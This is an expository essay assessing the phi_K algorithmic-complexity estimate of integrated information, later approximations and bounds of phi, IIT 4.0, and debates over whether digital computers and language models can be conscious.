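The program took 0.000736 seconds to find this. A brute-force search, which computed the outputs for all 512 starting states and then looked for the pattern, took 0.166334 seconds. The paper's main text reports a tenfold saving, but by these figures the program was about 226 times faster. It also used 2,440 bytes of memory, compared with 217,920 for the brute-force search.

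Much of the speedup comes from leaving out irrelevant nodes. The two gates have five inputs between them, so there are 32 combinations to check and 64 gate outputs to compute, whereas the brute-force search computed 4,608. A brute-force search limited to the same two gates would have been a fairer comparison. Neither time measures how long it takes to calculate phi.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also suggest that a system that answers such questions can in some sense explain its own behaviour, and they connect this to "internal experience". But they give the program a table of the network's wiring and a list of its gates, and the program works out the answer from those, so the network contributes nothing to the explanation. Because the program starts with this information, the example also doesn't show that it can discover the rules of an unknown system.

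### The evidence for linear growth

The claim that φ_K scales better than IIT 3.0 rests on five timings, all on the seven-node network. In each, the program searched for the starting states that turn off a given group of nodes.

| Nodes required to be off | Number of nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.000760 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.000647 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 0.000656 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.000900 |
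| 1 to 7 | 7 | 0.001248 |

From these the researchers conclude that the time grows linearly, "in contrast to IIT 3.0, where it grows exponentially". The time doesn't double with each added node. But the queries have only three different lengths, and times for the same length differ by up to 17%, so many other curves would fit as well as a straight line.

A more serious problem is that the two growth rates concern different variables. The computation needed for phi grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the network, but here the network always has seven nodes and only the length of the pattern changes.

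Making each query faster also does not reduce the number of queries. IIT 3.0 considers how each group of nodes constrains each other group, and a network of 20 nodes has up to 1.1 trillion such pairs. At a thousandth of a second per pair, going through them once would take about 35 years, even before the program made any cuts.

### Finding the least damaging cut

The paper is inconsistent about the search for the MIP. It introduces φ_K as a way around the exhaustive search, but also lists finding the MIP among the steps it keeps unchanged from IIT 3.0. A later passage adopts the algorithm of Kitazono and colleagues, and the conclusion leaves the connection between φ_K and the MIP to future work.

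According to the appendix, the printed method goes through every subset of nodes and every two-way division, so the search is exhaustive. At the level of the whole system, it keeps the largest difference that any division makes, although phi is defined by the smallest. This is probably a mistake, but a program that followed it would not compute phi.

Borrowing the other algorithm would not be a straightforward remedy, because its guarantee applies to mutual information, which measures how strongly the states of two parts depend on each other. Hidaka and Oizumi showed in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) that, for this measure, a method by Maurice Queyranne always finds the MIP. The number of evaluations grows only with the cube of the number of nodes.

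Kitazono and colleagues tested the method on two measures for which it has no such guarantee. In simulated networks of 14 nodes, it found the MIP every time for stochastic interaction, which also accounts for how the system changes over time. For geometric integrated information, which counts only causal influences between the parts, it succeeded in every network with random connections and in 97% of those made of two separate blocks. When it failed, the value hardly changed, but the method isolated a single node where the correct cut split the network in half. For stochastic interaction in a network of 100 nodes, they estimate that the method takes about 197 seconds and an exhaustive search would take 10^25 seconds.

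None of this automatically applies to IIT 3.0. Kitazono and colleagues use observed data rather than perturbing the system into every state. Queyranne's method also requires that swapping the two sides of a cut leave the loss unchanged, a condition that the one-way cuts of IIT 3.0 do not generally meet.

### Why the worst case stays hard

Even the queries cannot be fast for every network unless the satisfiability problem can always be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list of conditions such as "p or not-q or r". Deciding whether a network of AND and OR gates can produce a given pattern is just as hard.

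Such a problem can be turned into a network with two nodes for each variable, one standing for p and one for not-p. Both nodes feed into an OR gate and an AND gate. The target pattern has the OR gate on and the AND gate off, so exactly one node of the pair must have been on. Each condition also has its own OR gate, which takes input from the nodes for the terms in that condition and must be on in the target pattern. A starting state that produces this pattern exists exactly when the original problem has a solution.

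Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a method that answered all such queries in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Computing φ_K also requires counting the suitable starting states, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The difficulty arises in finding past states that fit the current states of several nodes at once. Future states are easier because the product needs only one gate at a time, and an AND gate with k inputs is on for only one of its 2^k input combinations.

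This is a limit on the worst case, and many real networks may be much easier. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that generating a large system's whole behaviour from its rules takes a lot of time and memory, and could become intractable. They also note that no general method can find the shortest description, but say they need only a set of short rules, not the shortest one.

That is a good answer for the probabilities, since any correct rule will do. It is less helpful for the claim that integrated systems are compressible, because when a search finds no short rule, the system may have none or the search may have missed it.

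### Checking a shortcut against exact phi

In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) made the kind of comparison that is missing for φ_K. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six nodes, in which each node turned on if its excitatory inputs sufficiently outweighed its inhibitory ones. For each network, they computed phi exactly with PyPhi and then calculated a range of measures that require less computation.

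Shortcuts within IIT 3.0 did very well. PyPhi's single-node approximation had a correlation above 0.996 with exact phi, though it saves little time.

Measures that avoid the IIT 3.0 calculation were much faster and less accurate. These measures describe a network as a whole, not its current state, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with peak phi, the network's highest phi in any state. Many networks had a peak phi of exactly 0 or 1, typically because they were reducible or consisted of a simple loop. Excluding these networks lowered the correlations.

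| Measure | Rank correlation with peak phi | Without networks whose peak phi is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Φ*, a measure based on the 2008 version of phi | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the network's activity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

A low score on these measures was a fairly good sign of low phi, but networks with high scores varied widely in phi. Networks with less compressible activity, as measured by Lempel-Ziv, tended to have higher phi, which bears on the compression argument. Like PCI, Lempel-Ziv measures how compressible a network's behaviour is, rather than the rule that produces it.

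Mutual information and stochastic interaction did worse, with correlations below 0.54. Queyranne's method is fast and finds the MIP for these measures with certainty or, in the tests so far, without error, but it is of limited use if the measures are poor guides to phi.

Nilsen and colleagues argue that a measure must agree with phi in small networks before anyone can use it to test IIT in large ones. This is the only check available, though passing it would not guarantee agreement in a brain. φ_K is well suited to this check because it is meant to estimate the same version of phi, and the paper's program already handles queries on seven nodes, one more than the largest networks Nilsen and colleagues studied.

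### Approximations and bounds since 2019

Work on living tissue still relies on proxies for integrated information. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) uses Φ_R, a measure of the information that two signals carry jointly. The researchers calculated it for each pair of selected electrodes, using only trials in which they had stimulated the network, and then repeatedly cut the resulting graph at its weakest point. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of electrodes, but pairs can miss what larger groups do together. For example, if C is the XOR of two random inputs A and B, neither input alone carries any information about C.

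The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) concludes that researchers have so far computed only proxies for IIT's measures, not approximations of them, and that nobody has computed phi for a real physical system. The single-node shortcut that Nilsen and colleagues tested is an approximation, but it needs the network's complete rules, which are available for a simulation and not for a brain.

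Approximating phi closely may be harder than it sounds. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied small noisy networks, using a version of phi defined as the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. A tiny change to a network can change which cut that is, and phi jumps if the new cut severs a different number of connections. In 400 random networks they found 849 such jumps, nearly all of which changed phi by at least a quarter. Near a jump, models that predicted the outcomes of perturbations almost perfectly still gave a value of phi that was off by more than 20% in one fit out of a hundred.

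This matters for extending φ_K from known gates to rules inferred from data, because a rule can fit the data very well and still give the wrong phi. Which nodes the rule covers also matters. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback and the other a one-way chain, that respond identically to every input after a fixed delay. Phi is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and zero for the chain, but a short rule for the inputs and outputs alone could not distinguish them. φ_K avoids this problem in its published examples, where the researchers know the rule of every node.

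For specially designed networks, one can prove a lower bound on phi without computing or approximating it. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, did this for a family of networks of increasing size, using IIT 4.0's definition of phi, and verified the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The bound exceeds 2.6 × 10^7 at 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 at 40. The bound applies only to this family. One definition generates all the networks in it, so their descriptions stay short while phi grows without limit, as with Aaronson's matrix.

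## 2019 to 2026: Tononi's theory and the question of conscious machines

In *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues treat phi as a possible way to describe the causal relation between a whole and its parts, "regardless of its purported relevance to consciousness". They take no position on whether phi measures consciousness. φ_K could therefore be accurate even if IIT were refuted, and its accuracy would not be evidence for IIT.

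### Systems that explain themselves

Zenil and his co-authors come closest to discussing consciousness when they describe a system that answers queries about itself. They write that such a system might see itself as capable of producing its behaviour "from an internal experience (configuration)". The word in brackets suggests that they mean an internal state and are not claiming that the system feels anything. They require the system to have short rules for its behaviour and an "explanatory interface" that reports which inputs lead to a given output. For example, a vending machine would qualify if it could print every combination of coins that releases a drink.

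The researchers hope that this approach will help deep-learning systems explain their "often obscure" behaviour, but they did not try it on a neural network. A neural network meets the method's first requirement, because its developers know all its connections, but its size is a problem. The largest network in the 2019 paper has nine nodes and 512 states, whereas a classifier for black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible inputs, and nobody knows a short rule that picks out the images it labels as cats.

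φ_K does not seem to have become a standard tool in research on IIT. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a research proposal with Tononi as a co-author, discuss how to estimate integrated information in large artificial systems. They name three heuristic measures (empirical, decoding and geometric phi), and φ_K is not among them. They consider even these three too unreliable to test IIT, because researchers have done little to check them against exact values. Their plan is to measure the error of new approximations on small networks and extrapolate it to larger ones.

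### What changed in IIT 4.0

φ_K estimates the phi of IIT 3.0, which Tononi and colleagues replaced with IIT 4.0 in 2023. Both versions start with the probabilities that each state leads to each other state, so a program that derives probabilities from short rules could still be useful. Most of the later steps are different.

In IIT 3.0, a group of nodes specifies a probability distribution over past or future states, and the earth mover's distance measures how much a cut changes it. In IIT 4.0, the group specifies one cause state and one effect state, and the measure is in intrinsic bits, or ibits. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe this measure as the informativeness of a transition in bits, weighted by the transition's probability. Suppose B copies A correctly three times in four. If A is on, the probability that B will turn on rises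 from 1/2 to 3/4, which gives 3/4 × log₂(3/2) = 0.44 ibits. The earth mover's distance for the same change is 0.25.

IIT 4.0 also separates two quantities. The first, φs, measures how far a system's causes and effects depend on its being a single whole. The set of units with the highest φs forms a "complex", which IIT treats as one entity. The second, Φ, adds up the integrated information of the causes and effects that the complex's subsets specify, and of the overlaps between them. According to IIT, Φ is the amount of consciousness. IIT 3.0 instead compared the whole causal structure before and after a cut, as φ_K still does.

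A more recent requirement is a bigger problem for φ_K. Marshall and colleagues write that a system must have alternatives to the state it selects, which makes some indeterminism essential. Two nodes that copy each other without noise therefore score zero. If each copy is right with probability η, the most likely next state has probability η², and the term −log₂ η² in the formula, written as −2 log₂ η, falls to zero when η is 1. The next state of any noiseless system has probability 1, so its score is also zero. All the networks in the 2019 paper consist of noiseless gates, so by this measure their integrated information is zero. Adding noise would also change the queries that φ_K relies on. These currently identify which starting states turn a node on, but with noise, the same starting state may turn it on one time and not the next.

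Another defect of IIT 3.0 is that phi can lack a unique value. For each group of nodes, the calculation requires finding the set of nodes on which the group has the most integrated effect, and several sets can tie. For example, suppose B and C both copy A without noise. By the earth mover's distance, A's effects on B alone, on C alone, and on both together all score 1/2. The joint effect scores no higher because the least damaging cut removes only one of the two connections. The choice among tied sets changes the causal structure and can change phi. A convention such as taking the largest set settles this case, but not a tie between sets of equal size.

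In 2023, Jake Hanson and Sara Walker showed that published values of phi were arbitrary choices among several equally valid ones, which often included both zero and a positive value for the same system. φ_K keeps this part of IIT 3.0, so it has the same problem. IIT 4.0 largely solves it with rules for breaking ties, which generally favour the candidate that gives the system more integrated information at the next stage. But a unique value can still be unstable. In small noisy networks, He and colleagues found that a tiny change could make phi jump.

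### The same behaviour from different wiring

IIT bases consciousness on the physical causes inside a system, so two devices that behave identically can differ in phi. If two nodes, A and B, copy each other, and A starts on and B off, A's successive states are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A row of 1,000 nodes, each copying its neighbour on the right, gives the same output at its left end for 1,000 steps if it starts with alternating ones and zeros. The pair has feedback, and its phi in IIT 3.0 is positive. Signals in the row travel only to the left, so its phi is zero.

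φ_K should be able to tell the pair from the row, because its program starts from the wiring and the gates and not from the output alone. But the 2019 paper is ambiguous about whether φ_K is supposed to follow a system's wiring or its behaviour. The researchers say that it goes beyond phi because it searches for the rules behind a system's behaviour "rather than generating a description of its possible causal connections". Yet an estimate of phi has to reflect the causal connections.

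Short rules are enough to calculate phi if they cover every node's response to every possible state, but they may not be enough if they cover less. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that an input-output function involves only some of a system's possible states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example from the main paper on IIT 4.0, in which three networks, each with three units, all go from 000 to 100 and then to 010. The networks are wired differently, and one has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes. A rule inferred from those three states could fit all three networks.

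In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) acknowledge the general problem that different mechanisms can fit the same observations, so a good fit need not reveal the true cause. They use Algorithmic Information Dynamics to study mechanisms, "not as a claim that algorithmic complexity alone identifies causal truth". This is more cautious than the 2019 paper, whose criterion for a causal relation compares only the lengths of two descriptions.

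### Tononi on digital computers

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall et al., 2024), which Tononi co-authored, applies IIT to a small computer that simulates a network of four units with feedback. The computer's registers store the network's current state and rule table, a multiplexer looks up the next state, and a clock controls when the state changes. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one update of the network, and the two go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

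| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | 391.25 ibits | at most 6 ibits |

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. When the researchers replaced the network with one that follows a different rule, the network's causal structure changed substantially, but the computer's remained much the same. Grouping the computer's components into larger units did not reproduce the network's structure either. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in a brain, without having a person's experience.

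According to IIT, each of the computer's 24 complexes has a small Φ and therefore a minimal experience, but the computer as a whole has none. The four-unit network is also noiseless, so its own score would be zero under the newer requirement. Marshall and colleagues plan to include noise in their next comparison, which will use a neuromorphic computer, whose parallel hardware is modelled on the nervous system.

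Findlay and colleagues contrast their result with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, point out that the network and the computer produce the same output by different algorithms. A functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters could therefore agree that only one of them is conscious. The real disagreement is about a computer that follows the brain's algorithm on hardware with a different causal structure. IIT implies that this computer would lack the experience, while a functionalist would say the experience is present.

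Talking with such a machine could not settle whether it is conscious, because it would describe its experiences exactly as the person does. Marshall and colleagues propose testing IIT on healthy adults and then extending it to machines. This approach is reasonable but limited, because causal structure and function tend to change together in people. During dreamless sleep, for example, the brain becomes less integrated and also stops doing most of what a functionalist associates with consciousness.

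Marshall and colleagues limit their verdict to standard digital computers, which pass information through a few central bottlenecks. They leave open whether neuromorphic or quantum computers could be conscious. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) go further in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, concluding that silicon-based AI is "unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not conscious. They argue that intelligence and consciousness are different, that computational functionalism is open to challenge, and that consciousness may depend on what a system is made of.

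IIT supports the first two arguments better than the third. It allows any material to be conscious if the causal structure is right, and neuromorphic chips can be made of silicon. The case against silicon itself has to come from other theories, such as Seth's own view that consciousness is rooted in how a living body regulates itself.

In *Unconscious by default?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects to the first argument. He points out that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". By this definition, anything a psychologist could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence, even if it accompanies consciousness in people. Research comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people has linked consciousness to functions such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. Fleming thinks that whether such functions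 need biology is an empirical question, and that it is arbitrary to assume that only consciousness needs it.

The objection is a good argument against using the definition to decide the question. It is weaker against IIT, which specifies a physical difference that engineers could look for in a chip. But under IIT, psychological tests are irrelevant to whether a machine is conscious, and Fleming argues that the science of consciousness has made progress through such tests.

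### Zenil on language models

Zenil's 2026 paper is about whether language models can reason from data in the best possible way and improve themselves without limit. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some researchers have argued that this training approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program able to produce the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Zenil and colleagues reply that training only teaches a model to match the probabilities in its data. A model may learn some short programs, but the training objective does not make it weight programs by length.

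They tested 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a set of 177,591 programs. The benchmark was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor that uses only how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture of predictors gives this code a weight of 0.10, the mixture assigns any sequence at least a tenth of the probability the code assigns. Its total loss can therefore exceed the code's by at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, however long the sequence.

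After 24 digits, every model was further behind than that. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means a model gave a sequence about a hundred-billionth of the probability that simple counting gave it. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. The models also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs produces.

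The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose. In Solomonoff induction, the weight of the counting code depends on the length of its shortest program, and a length of 100 bits would allow a gap of about 100 bits. Vitányi's objection to CTM concerned the same unknown constant. The growth of the gaps is therefore better evidence than their size, because the gap for a true Solomonoff mixture would eventually stop growing. A test of 256 digits can suggest that a model's gap will keep growing, but cannot prove it.

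In Zenil and colleagues' argument about self-improvement, a model generates the training data for its successor. If the successor learns to reproduce that data perfectly, it is no better than its predecessor. If it learns something different, the difference may be an improvement or a defect, and determining which requires an outside standard. An experiment, a proof checker or a measurement of engineering performance could provide one. In their view, the system must remain open to correction by something other than its own output, though not necessarily by people.

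They make an exception for "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system builds and tests explicit models such as programs, equations or causal models. A neural network counts if it really does this. They place Fable and Astra, two systems from leading AI developers, in this category. They describe both as no longer purely statistical and as better, though still limited, candidates for higher forms of induction. Their negative result therefore applies to next-token training by itself, not to the leading AI systems of 2026.

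This argument is about intelligence and does not settle whether language models are conscious. Neither does the 2015 proposal by Zenil and his co-authors that compression is necessary for consciousness. The 2026 paper's title calls language models lossy compressors, but Zenil and his co-authors did not specify in 2015 how good the compression has to be. Under IIT, the relevant system would be the hardware anyway. The same language model could make identical predictions on a standard chip and a neuromorphic chip that differ in phi.
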